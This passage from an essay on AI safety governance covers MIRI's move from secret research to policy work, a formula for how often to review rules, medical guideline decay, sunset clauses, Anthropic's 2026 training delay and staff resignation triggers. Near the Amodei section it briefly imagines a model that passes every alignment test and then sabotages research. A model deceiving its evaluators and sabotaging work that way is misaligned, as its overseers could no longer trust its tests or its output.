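By Soares's 2018 reasoning, this expectation also weakened one argument for secrecy, because a theory that takes a decade to influence capabilities research does less harm if AGI arrives first. The other arguments were weaker too. MIRI had adopted the policy partly to speed up research it had since cut back.

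MIRI's view of the public changed over a few months in 2023. In February Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and, according to Stewart, prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected.

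MIRI's belief about governments changed least. Bourgon acknowledged that an international halt faced obvious difficulties, which was why MIRI had until recently put more hope in a technical solution, despite seeing little progress towards one. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but now thought everything else was even less likely to. MIRI came to favor diplomacy over research without becoming optimistic about governments, and much of that shift came from losing faith in research. Someone who still had faith in alignment research could accept all the news about public opinion and have no reason to follow MIRI.

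A MIRI staff member disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the announcement. This person supported a short push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They thought persuading company leaders and building a scientific consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A reader was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical work.

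### What replaced the research

MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. Because governments can prepare the off switch before deciding whether to use it, the proposal partly addresses the fear that early regulation would commit them to the wrong rules.

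Public communication came next, mainly to support the policy work, and alignment research continued on a smaller scale. MIRI also set up a team to study the technical side of regulation. The team began with two researchers, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Its tasks included finding weaknesses in companies' safety policies and answering requests for comment from American, European and United Nations bodies.

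The change put MIRI's funding at risk, because donors who had paid for mathematics might not want to pay for campaigning. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and planned to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. It warned that it would have to drastically scale back its ambitions if the new strategy proved hard to fund. Its reserves gave it more time to find out than a smaller group might have had.

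By then MIRI was also preparing a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Governments have not agreed to the halt MIRI wants, though Bourgon had never predicted that they would.

### Technical secrets and public warnings

AI safety researchers often did not distinguish between publishing a dangerous technical detail and saying publicly that AI is dangerous. They once had some reason for this, because warning an official who had not yet taken AI seriously could itself have been an information hazard.

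Whether to keep research secret and whether to warn powerful people about AI's dangers depend on different premises, though. ChatGPT's fame has little bearing on whether to keep a training method secret, since a method can remain unknown even when everybody is talking about AI. But once millions of people were using chatbots and company leaders were signing statements about extinction, it became much harder to believe that silence about the danger would keep powerful people from taking an interest. A researcher could therefore start giving warnings in 2023 while still keeping their results secret.

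Leahy campaigned for governments to halt AGI development while Conjecture's secrecy policy was in force. The policy covered only information that could advance AGI capabilities, and it expressly excluded facts that were merely bad for the company's reputation. During that time he also signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and spoke at the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. MIRI could also campaign without publishing its withheld research, because Yudkowsky and Bourgon could argue from systems the public had already seen.

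Secrecy can still make it hard to warn people when the best evidence is a technical secret. A researcher may believe that AGI is close because she has seen an unpublished training method work. Describing the method would spread it, but without the description people would have to take her word for it. Even a hint may reveal too much. Conjecture, for example, told staff not to reveal its interest in a published technique for training networks faster. A reader of the policy asked how, under such rules, to convince a friend that AGI was near. One partial solution is to show the evidence privately to a few people whom the audience already trusts and let them say publicly whether it supports the warning.

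### Talking to governments

Fear of how officials would react was only one reason MIRI had kept its distance from government. Soares wrote in 2018 that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable, but MIRI left it to others because outreach already made up most of the work people did out of concern about AGI, and he thought MIRI was better at research. This division of labour lost much of its justification when the research failed. MIRI's failure did not give people who had stayed silent for fear of starting a race any reason to change their minds.

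Bourgon saw officials' response firsthand in December 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties invited him and fifteen others to a forum on catastrophic risks from AI. Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Senators and their staff listened and took notes. Bourgon wrote that at the start of that year, MIRI would not have predicted this much interest.

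This is good evidence that some senior officials were willing to hear the argument. Both parties took part, which also counts a little against the fear that AI risk would immediately become a partisan issue. But the senators had chosen to hold a forum on doomsday scenarios, so they were probably more interested than their colleagues. The most serious worry about government contact was that legislators would want their country to race, and the forum did little to test it, because a legislator who listens politely to a warning may still want that.

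There was also a risk that someone would make the case badly. In 2023 Conjecture's anonymous critics said they had heard that its outreach was making policymakers less sympathetic to the field, and feared that it would stop others from building important relationships. Their sources had asked for confidentiality, so the critics gave no details and outsiders couldn't check the claim. But the worry is reasonable even if it was unfair to Conjecture. An official who has had one bad meeting about AI risk may refuse the next one, and the person who caused the problem may never find out.

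### Whether the change came too late

The argument that MIRI waited too long relies largely on MIRI's own account. By December 2020 its leaders had lost most of their hope in the research that had been their reason for leaving politics to others. Their public campaign began more than two years later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and other companies were rushing to compete. People responded better than MIRI had expected, so it may have misjudged the public for years without knowing it.

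*thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes one way that secrecy can outlast its usefulness. An organization continues the policy because of early successes, while the damage to its institutional health builds up and makes the policy harder to undo. If it later publicizes those successes and hides its recent failures, outsiders keep supporting it. The argument only partly fits MIRI. The closed retreats were an early success that encouraged more secrecy, but MIRI told the public within about two years that the research had largely failed. Some secretive institutions also do well for a long time. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

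Defenders of the early caution can reply that ChatGPT changed the audience, because by 2023 officials could try at their desks a technology they would have had to imagine in 2021. MIRI's surprise at its reception doesn't show that the same warning would have worked earlier. Soares had also argued that campaigning too soon achieves little. In 1998, he wrote, even serious thinkers about AI risk often talked nonsense, and scientists could tell. Yet he thought Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had cleared up much of this confusion, so that reason for waiting no longer applied by the time MIRI adopted its secrecy policy.

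MIRI's caution about publishing technical results is easier to defend than its public silence. In 2018 it could not tell which of its ideas might help capabilities researchers, and it could always publish later. Withholding the results mainly deprived it of criticism and of whatever other groups might have built on the work. But MIRI could have tested the belief behind its public silence with little effort. In 2021, when its research was faltering, it could have sent two or three people to talk privately with legislators' staff about arguments already published in Bostrom's book. A good response might have brought the campaign forward by a year or more, and a poor one would have supported further waiting.

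## How often to reconsider a rule

MIRI could have easily tested its view of politicians in 2021, but it held many other beliefs, and a group that kept testing all of them would get little else done. Each review of a rule takes time and gives anyone who wants to drop the rule another chance to argue against it. But if reviews are rare, people may follow a rule for years after the reason for it has gone.

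### When it is rational not to think again

The philosopher Michael Bratman explained why people gain from not constantly reopening their decisions. As Richard Holton summarizes him in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, an intention closes off further deliberation and helps people coordinate. A researcher who has decided against capabilities jobs doesn't need to weigh every recruiter's email, and her colleagues can plan next year's projects around her. Bratman and two co-authors turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, by one of those co-authors, Martha Pollack, describes an agent that ignores new options that conflict with its current plans, unless an option looks important enough to trigger an override defined in advance. Such an agent will sometimes pass up a better option, but the hope is that it still does better overall than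 one that stops to consider everything.

Holton is more interested in temptation. He calls an intention a resolution if it is partly meant to defeat desires the person fears she will have later. In his main example, a smoker wants to quit but also wants each cigarette as it comes. No single cigarette does much harm, and she can smoke this one and still quit soon, so if she decides case by case, she may never quit. A researcher who joins one capabilities project, intending to stop after it, can reason the same way about the next.

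Holton describes weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Some revisions are reasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, carrying on would be mere stubbornness. Holton also thinks a person isn't weak-willed if she drops a resolution because she has become convinced that its premise is false. If the evidence should not have convinced her, she has only made an ordinary mistake. But this defence fails if her conviction was a rationalization prompted by the tempting desire.

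Whether a researcher is responding to changed circumstances or to temptation depends on what caused her new belief. Suppose she concludes that her refusal to do capabilities work makes no difference because others will do the same work within weeks. If she decided this after two other groups published ideas she had withheld, circumstances changed. If she learned nothing new about other groups and decided it in the week a company offered to triple her pay, temptation is the more likely cause, though the belief could be true in either case.

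She may be unable to tell which it was. A review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* explains that people who give in to temptation typically change their minds about what is best, so they don't feel they are acting against their own judgement. Holton's remedy is to think of a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and a second to stand by the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Alida Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar doubt, that extra reasons for holding firm may not be enough because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

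*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers another reply, that a person should take into account her disagreement with her own past judgement. The researcher's earlier self thought about the same question and reached a different answer, which is some reason to doubt the new one. It is a weaker reason if she has since learned something important. She can therefore ask what would have changed her earlier self's mind. The two groups' papers might have, but the salary offer would not. A note she wrote when she adopted the rule would help, since her memory of her reasons may have shifted along with her judgement. Choosing the date of the next review long beforehand also helps, so that she doesn't reconsider the rule only when someone offers her a job.

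### A formula for the interval

This small model, with invented numbers, is only an illustration of what the interval between reviews depends on. Let λ be the chance per day that a rule's premise fails, c the harm from each day that people follow the rule after its premise has failed, and k the effort of one review, in the same units as c. People review the rule every T days, and each time they find any failure and correct the rule.

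Reviews then cost k/T per day. The chance that the premise fails between two reviews is about λT, as long as λT is small. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average the rule stays outdated for T/2 days, at a cost of cT/2. Multiplying this by λT and dividing by the T days of the interval gives cλT/2 per day. The total cost per day is about

$$\frac{k}{T} + \frac{c\lambda T}{2}.$$

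Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + cλ/2, equals zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{c\lambda}}.$$

If k = 2, c = 0.2 and λ = 0.001, one review is as burdensome as ten days under an outdated rule, and a premise lasts 1,000 days on average. The best interval between reviews is then about 141 days. If premises fail four times as fast, the interval only halves, to about 71 days, because it depends on the square root of λ.

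People can also loosen a sound rule by mistake during a review. Suppose each review carries a 5 percent chance of this, with a loss of 120. This adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 120 = 6 to every review, so k rises from 2 to 8 and the best interval at the original λ doubles to about 283 days. A loss of 120 equals the loss from 600 days under an outdated rule. That may be too low if the mistake leads to publishing a dangerous method and too high if it leads to an unnecessary meeting with an official.

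| Failure rate λ | Cost of a review k | Interval from the formula | Interval without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 141 days | 149 days |
| 0.004 | 2 | 71 days | 78 days |
| 0.001 | 8 | 283 days | 314 days |
| 0.004 | 8 | 141 days | 178 days |

As the last row shows, faster AI progress does not necessarily call for more frequent reviews. If a rule's premises fail four times as fast but competition also makes people more likely to loosen the rule by mistake, the best interval between reviews may not shrink.

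Reviewing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total cost by only 25 percent. Improving the reviews matters more than getting the interval exactly right. Cutting the chance of a wrong loosening from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers k from 8 to 3.2 and, with the interval adjusted to match, reduces the total cost by 37 percent.

The model leaves out several complications. Most rules have more than one premise, and the premises' failure rates add up if a rule loses its reason when any one of them fails. A rule with four independent premises that each fail at a rate of 0.001 therefore needs the 71-day interval. Real reviews also miss some failures. Finally, the model treats every failure alike, but a failed premise sometimes means that a rule has become too weak, and each day of delay could then do far more harm than the assumed 0.2.

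People also learn of changes, such as the release of ChatGPT, without waiting for a scheduled review. The chance of wrongly loosening a rule probably rises above 5 percent when a rival pulls ahead, which is also when people are most likely to call for a review. Outsiders who rely on a rule may also trust it less if its owners reopen it every few months, which the model doesn't account for.

### Simulated agents in slow and fast worlds

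Computer scientists have used simulations to study the drawbacks of reconsidering. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simple version of Tileworld, a grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. In several types of environment, they compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They showed that sticking to plans can be effective.

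Pollack repeated and extended the work in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes of the same shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 steps per run. The most committed agents seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed stopped to assess every change they noticed.

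The most committed agents scored higher on average at every speed. Their advantage grew as the world sped up and then shrank, and at the slowest and fastest settings it was too small to distinguish from chance. Pollack explains that agents in a slow world usually have enough time to deliberate, so thinking less gains them little. As the world speeds up, they lose more each time they pause to think. But in a very fast world, an agent can complete only a few of the tasks that appear, so it also loses more by ignoring a good new one.

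The formula calls for more frequent reviews whenever change is faster, but it assumes that the cost of a review stays fixed. That assumption fails in Tileworld, where the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, so the agent loses more by thinking when change is faster. If k and λ rise by the same factor, the formula leaves the interval unchanged. Something similar could happen at an AI safety group if its staff have to drop urgent work for each review, or if the evidence they gather is out of date by the time they meet.

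Agents do better still if they can decide when to reconsider. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) built an agent that treats deliberation as one of its possible actions. At each step it estimates how much it would gain from revising its plan, and deliberates only if that is more than it would lose by spending the time. In Tileworld this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. Ideally, according to Schut and Wooldridge, an agent reconsiders only when doing so will change its intentions.

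People can't copy this agent closely, because it already knew how often its world changed, and that rate stayed constant. Schut and Wooldridge concede that these assumptions may be very demanding. The simulated agents also had no salaries or rivals, and deliberation never tempted them to abandon a good plan for a bad reason. The experiments therefore account for the time that reviews take, but not for the risk of wrongly loosening a rule, which raised k from 2 to 8.

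### How fast medical advice goes out of date

Medicine has the best evidence on how to measure λ, because it has thousands of dated, written recommendations. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked whether 17 guidelines from a US government agency were still valid. They searched for newer evidence and surveyed the 170 members of the panels that wrote the guidelines, 71 percent of whom replied. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The team could not reach a conclusion about the last one.

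Researchers estimated that a tenth of the guidelines they studied were outdated after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years. To be cautious, they based their advice on the lower end of the first estimate's uncertainty range, 2.6 years, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

These figures don't fit a constant failure rate. If every guideline still current had the same chance of becoming outdated each year, and half were outdated after 5.8 years, the first tenth would have been outdated in less than one year instead of 3.6. Guidelines of this kind can apparently wait longer for their first review than for later ones, although 17 guidelines are too few to be sure.

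Systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, aged differently. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 of them. The signals that a review needed updating included a change of at least 50 percent in the estimated size of a main effect and new information about harm. Seven percent of the reviews already had a signal on the day they were published. Fifteen percent had one within a year, 23 percent within two years and half within 5.5 years. This is close to a constant rate of about 0.00035 per day, roughly a third of the λ in the example.

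Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, which in the formula would shorten the best interval by 39 percent. A single interval for all rules is therefore probably wrong for most of them. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle et al., 2001) had already warned that scheduled reviews waste effort in fields that change slowly and come too late in fields that change quickly.

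The covid-19 pandemic was a faster-moving case. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) searched for new evidence every week and updated individual recommendations. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 of these recommendations until August 2022. NICE updated or withdrew them at a rate of about 0.0015 per recommendation per day. With the invented costs from the example, k = 2 and c = 0.2, this rate would give a review every 114 days. The median lifespan was 335 days for recommendations about drugs and 739 days for those about organizing services.

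Many recommendations also ended at about the same age. Across all the recommendations, the median lifespan was 739 days, and three quarters had ended by 781 days. About a quarter therefore ended within the same six-week age range, probably because NICE withdrew whole groups together. The study measured when NICE changed its advice, which isn't quite the same as when the advice became wrong, and some of the changes only affected the wording.

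Full reviews often leave the conclusion unchanged. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 204 updated reviews that each pooled trials on a main outcome. Only eight reached a new conclusion, and 111 had no new trials to add to the pooled result.

A more limited check can avoid some of this waste. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on six topics in which a limited search found fewer studies than a full one but missed none that experts thought important to the decision. In the example, a check that costs 0.5 instead of 2 would be worth doing every 71 days. If the people who check the premises have no power to change the rule, they also can't loosen it by mistake. An AI safety group could therefore check a rule's premises about every ten weeks and reopen the rule only when a check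 finds a problem.

### Why there is no failure rate for AI safety rules

Nobody seems to have measured how fast the premises of AI safety rules fail. This is hard to measure partly because people rarely wrote those premises down. MIRI is better documented than most, but it is still unclear when the premises of its 2018 secrecy policy failed. One could choose December 2020, when Soares wrote off most of the research the policy was meant to speed up, or autumn 2023, when many of MIRI's researchers said in its poll that they expected AGI within a decade. One could also argue that the policy is still justified, because some of the withheld ideas might help capabilities researchers.

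There are also few rules to study, and the best-known ones are known because someone changed them. An estimate of λ from those alone would be too high. The medical researchers avoided this by including still-valid guidelines in their samples. A comparable study of AI safety would have to include groups that quietly kept to their rules, such as Kulveit's in Prague.

Some premises, such as the belief that nobody else knows a secret, are hard to check. Rules can also lose their justification without any new evidence. Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues list changes in people's values and in available resources among the reasons to update a guideline, and both can change at an AI safety group.

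Organizations could still make a first measurement by listing their premises, deciding in advance what would count as a failure, and asking outsiders to check the list every few months. If they followed 100 premises for two years, they would expect about 52 failures at the rate in the example and about 22 at the rate for systematic reviews, so even a small register could be enough to distinguish a fast rate from a slow one. The estimate would be less precise than a sample of 100 would normally give, because many groups rely on the same premises and a single event such as the release of ChatGPT could overturn dozens at once.

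Until someone does this, a group has to guess λ. Suppose it puts λ between the rate for systematic reviews and 0.004. With k = 2 and c = 0.2, the best interval is between 71 and 241 days, and a review every 130 days would be at most about a fifth worse than the ideal. But if each review also carries the 5 percent risk of a damaging wrong loosening, the same 130-day schedule could be nearly twice as bad as the ideal. The group therefore needs to know how often its reviews go wrong at least as much as it needs to know λ, and the medical studies did not measure this error rate.

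## Sunset clauses, review dates and event triggers

Reviews sometimes end without a decision. The person in charge may be away, the reviewers may disagree, or someone who gains from delay may keep asking for more evidence. What happens to the rule then depends on whether it has a sunset clause, a review date or an event trigger.

| Device | What starts it | If nobody acts | Who has to make a case |
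|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A set date | The rule ends | People who want to keep the rule |
| Review date | A set date | The rule stays in force | People who want to change it |
| Event trigger that starts a review | An event named in advance | The rule stays in force | People who want to change it |
| Event trigger that changes the rule | An event named in advance | The new requirement applies | People who want the old requirement back |

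Whether a rule lapses or continues by default can matter more than how well anyone judges it. Suppose three people each judge a rule correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless all three agree to renew it. A sound rule then survives with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent, and an outdated one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Under a review date, the rule continues unless all three agree to repeal it, so a sound rule survives 99 percent of the time and an outdated one 49 percent. If everyone had to vote and a simple majority decided, the group would reach the right answer 90 percent of the time in both cases, because the default matters only when a minority can block or postpone a decision.

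A sunset clause is risky for a rule that protects people, because the rule lapses unless people agree to renew it. An engineer who dislikes a ban on training larger models can end it by preventing agreement before the date, without persuading his colleagues that the ban is wrong. A review date can be abused in the opposite way, because the rule stays in force until someone changes it. A coordinator whose authority comes from keeping secrets can preserve that authority by always being too busy to discuss releasing them.

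### What expiry dates have done in legislation

Texas has put sunset dates on its agencies since 1977. State law sets a date on which an agency will cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2025). The agency first evaluates itself. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then study it, starting with whether the state still needs it, and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. If the legislature doesn't pass the bill, the agency may continue for up to a year while it closes.

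Most agencies survive sunset review. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. In that time the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, and abolished another 54 while transferring or consolidating their work. That is about one abolition for every six reviews. In 2007, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature*, legislators continued 14 agencies, abolished one, abolished another but moved its functions elsewhere, and gave one more agency two years so that the commission could keep evaluating it.

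The reviews can bring about change even when few agencies are abolished, because legislators can also reform an agency in the bill that continues it. The commission reports that 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001 have become law. But the commission is reporting on its own success, and the figure doesn't show how many of those reforms needed the threat of abolition. Texas could partly test this, because it also reviews a few bodies that it won't abolish, such as river authorities. A bill in the Texas Legislature set out the same arrangement for an investigative office, which would not end solely because legislators failed to continue it after its review. If the reviews of these bodies led to as many reforms as the other reviews, the expiry dates would be adding little.

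Expiry also gives leverage to people with other aims. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, complains that interest groups use these "must pass" bills to enlarge agencies, and wants to repeal the provisions it thinks allow this. Renewal also attracts the people with the most to lose. The Texas Comptroller reported that the commission received about 2,500 public comments when its staff proposed deregulating or transferring several health licensing programs in 2014–15. A protective rule at an AI company may have no one to speak up for it, since the people it protects have probably never heard of it, while the staff it slows down will all know when it expires.

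The Texas Lottery Commission ended in 2025, when the legislature declined to pass a bill to continue it. The lottery itself continues because a separate law moved it to another agency and ordered a further limited review in 2028–29. Legislators could let the commission lapse because they had already decided what would replace it.

An expiry date forces a vote on a rule, but the quality of that vote depends on the information available to the people voting. Congress has had mixed results with expiry dates on surveillance powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, including one that officials used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was up for renewal,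 and let the provision itself lapse in 2020. The 2015 deadline gave critics a chance to demand reform, but they had known what to demand only since 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme. In earlier renewals, most legislators had voted without the public knowing how officials used the power.

Delay also had a different effect in this case than it would for an AI safety rule, because officials lose authority when a surveillance power expires, while a company becomes free to train larger models when a ban on training them expires.

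### Choosing an event to watch for

Even with well-timed reviews, a rule can stay outdated for months. An event trigger lets people act on evidence when it arrives. AI companies' safety policies rely heavily on triggers called if-then commitments, which require a company to have specified safeguards in place if a model proves to have a specified dangerous ability.

The event has to be something that people can recognize when it happens. Companies can precisely measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, which makes it an appealing trigger. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. A law that applies only above some amount of training compute could therefore become outdated quickly,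 and they expect regulators to find it difficult to update. They would rather have the law cover large developers than particular models. Their advice is about laws, but it also applies to a group's own rules, where even a precise number is a poor trigger if the danger stops tracking it.

People who dislike a trigger can also change it before the event occurs. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4.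 Anthropic had removed the promise before the release. Its main list of changes did not flag the removal, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

If-then commitments were meant to be revised often from the start. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) described them as early versions that companies would try out, find faults in and improve. It suggested that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Frequent revision is reasonable while the field is still learning what to measure, but a company that may revise a trigger at any time can do so just before the trigger takes effect. One remedy is to apply a loosened trigger only to models that the company has not yet begun to train.

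A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose a danger begins at some level of ability D, measuring a model takes m months, and preparing safeguards takes r months. If ability doubles every τ months, the trigger has to be no higher than

$$D \cdot 2^{-(m+r)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the danger begins when models can do 100-hour tasks, and a group needs one month for measurement and two and a half for preparation. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every seven months, a trigger at 71 hours is just early enough. If it doubles every three and a half months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizons, the trigger has to be at 50 hours. A group that kept the 71-hour trigger would have less than two months to do three and a half months of work. Triggers that depend on the pace of AI therefore need their own review dates.

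### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 combined several of these devices. The company had moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of making a model) for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and it introduced the 14-day wait.

| Measure | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
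| Wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days after training | None for ending the wait |
| Longer wait in future | None reported | None reported |
| Start of pre-training for the next model | January | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of new frontier models | None reported | Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse |
| Halt to AI development | None | Anthropic stops believing that it can build AI safely |

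The 14-day wait is a small sunset clause that applies separately to each model that advances the frontier. It ends automatically, without anyone having to show that the model is safe to use in capabilities research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the wait doesn't cover security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. Amodei called the wait an experiment, but press accounts of his essay mention neither a date for judging it nor a result that would lead to a longer wait.

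According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei recommended that Congress require the whole field to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait. Here too, the wait would end by default, so an agency with doubts about a model would have to extend it before time ran out. An understaffed agency would let models through by doing nothing. Congress could reverse the default by requiring the developer to show what it had learned about the model before using it.

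A 60-day wait would probably change how Anthropic develops models, whereas a 14-day wait would mainly postpone the same process. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 48 days later. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, but if the company finishes training models at similar intervals, a 14-day wait would take up less than a third of the gap, and each model could still help build the next. A 60-day wait would outlast the gap, so a model could help only with later generations.

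The January date is closer to a review date with a condition attached. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Read literally, this means training starts in January unless someone objects, so staff with doubts have to make their case. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, instead describes a pause that lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, so the people who want to start would have to make theirs. These readings could lead to different decisions if the evidence in January is unclear.

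Outsiders can't check the condition under either reading, because Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory. The company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. Those are signs of effort, but outsiders don't know how many issues remain or how many would be too many. The essay in Tech Trenches adds that no outsider saw the original November date, and that the 14-day rule has no published log of which jobs used a new model. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

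Some of this would be easy to fix. Anthropic could tell METR the dates when each model finished training and first contributed to capabilities research. It could also write down in December what it would need to see in January. Neither step would reveal how it trains models.

Amodei's most far-reaching condition is also the hardest to observe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development, partly because he believes people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. The people who would have to change their minds also have a great deal to lose by doing so. For this promise to work as a trigger, Amodei would have to name results that would change his mind, such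 as a model that passes every alignment test and then sabotages research.

He may be moving towards something like that for the industry. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants a law that blocks the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, the company would have to justify going ahead.

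### Conditions for resigning

Employees can write triggers for themselves. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, tells people who take such jobs to be ready to quit and to keep savings and friends outside the company. These precautions make leaving possible but don't settle when to do it. A participant in the discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that employees publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider reversing course, and red lines, at which they would reverse course. In the terms used here, a yellow line starts a review and a red line changes what the person must do.

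One Anthropic employee says they wrote down such conditions, some before joining and others as issues arose. The conditions include coming to think that Anthropic is bad for the world on balance, losing trust in the integrity of its leaders, and a severe or wilful violation of its safety policy. Another is the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board, without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Anyone could notice the abolition of the trust, but the job might bias the employee's judgement of the company's overall effect on the world. A critic pointed out a gap in the condition about the safety policy. Anthropic can rewrite the policy by its own procedure, as it did in February 2026, and whatever the new version permits is then not a violation.

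Several senior people at Google made a pledge that did not specify what event would require them to act. In 2018 Jeff Dean, later the company's chief scientist, and Demis Hassabis pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI without a binding restriction on such weapons. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent months trying to prevent the deal, thought the pledge required its signers to leave. He rejected the possible objection that a contract does not support a use just by failing to forbid it, but the pledge had no clause that settled the question. Dean left by early August, and Turner later noted that no public information linked Dean's departure to the deal.

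A trigger would have had to be quite specific to settle whether staying broke the pledge, for example "I will resign within 30 days if Google signs a military contract without a binding ban on autonomous weapons". Even then, the signers might not have known when it applied. Turner says that Google never announced the deal internally and that he heard of it through a messaging group. An employee who writes such a condition would also need to decide what to do if the company won't say whether the event has occurred. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner gives pledge-signers three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or leave, as he did on 9 June.

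Published red lines may also become a formality. In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush recalls suggesting them to a capabilities researcher from Anthropic at a party. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement that committed them to nothing. Lovkush then proposed that employees state every six months that they have weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave, reasoning that few would claim this falsely. By the end, they were discussing a private conversation every six months instead. Lovkush warns that his memory of the evening is very shaky.

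All these regular reviews leave an employee in the job if she does nothing. She could reverse the default by telling a trusted friend that she will resign on a certain date unless she has written a fresh case for staying and discussed it with him. A sunset clause works better here than on a safety rule, because doing nothing leads to the more cautious outcome. She might be too busy to write the case and lose a job in which she was doing good, but writing it is up to her and no colleague can block it.

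### A written rule for a private idea

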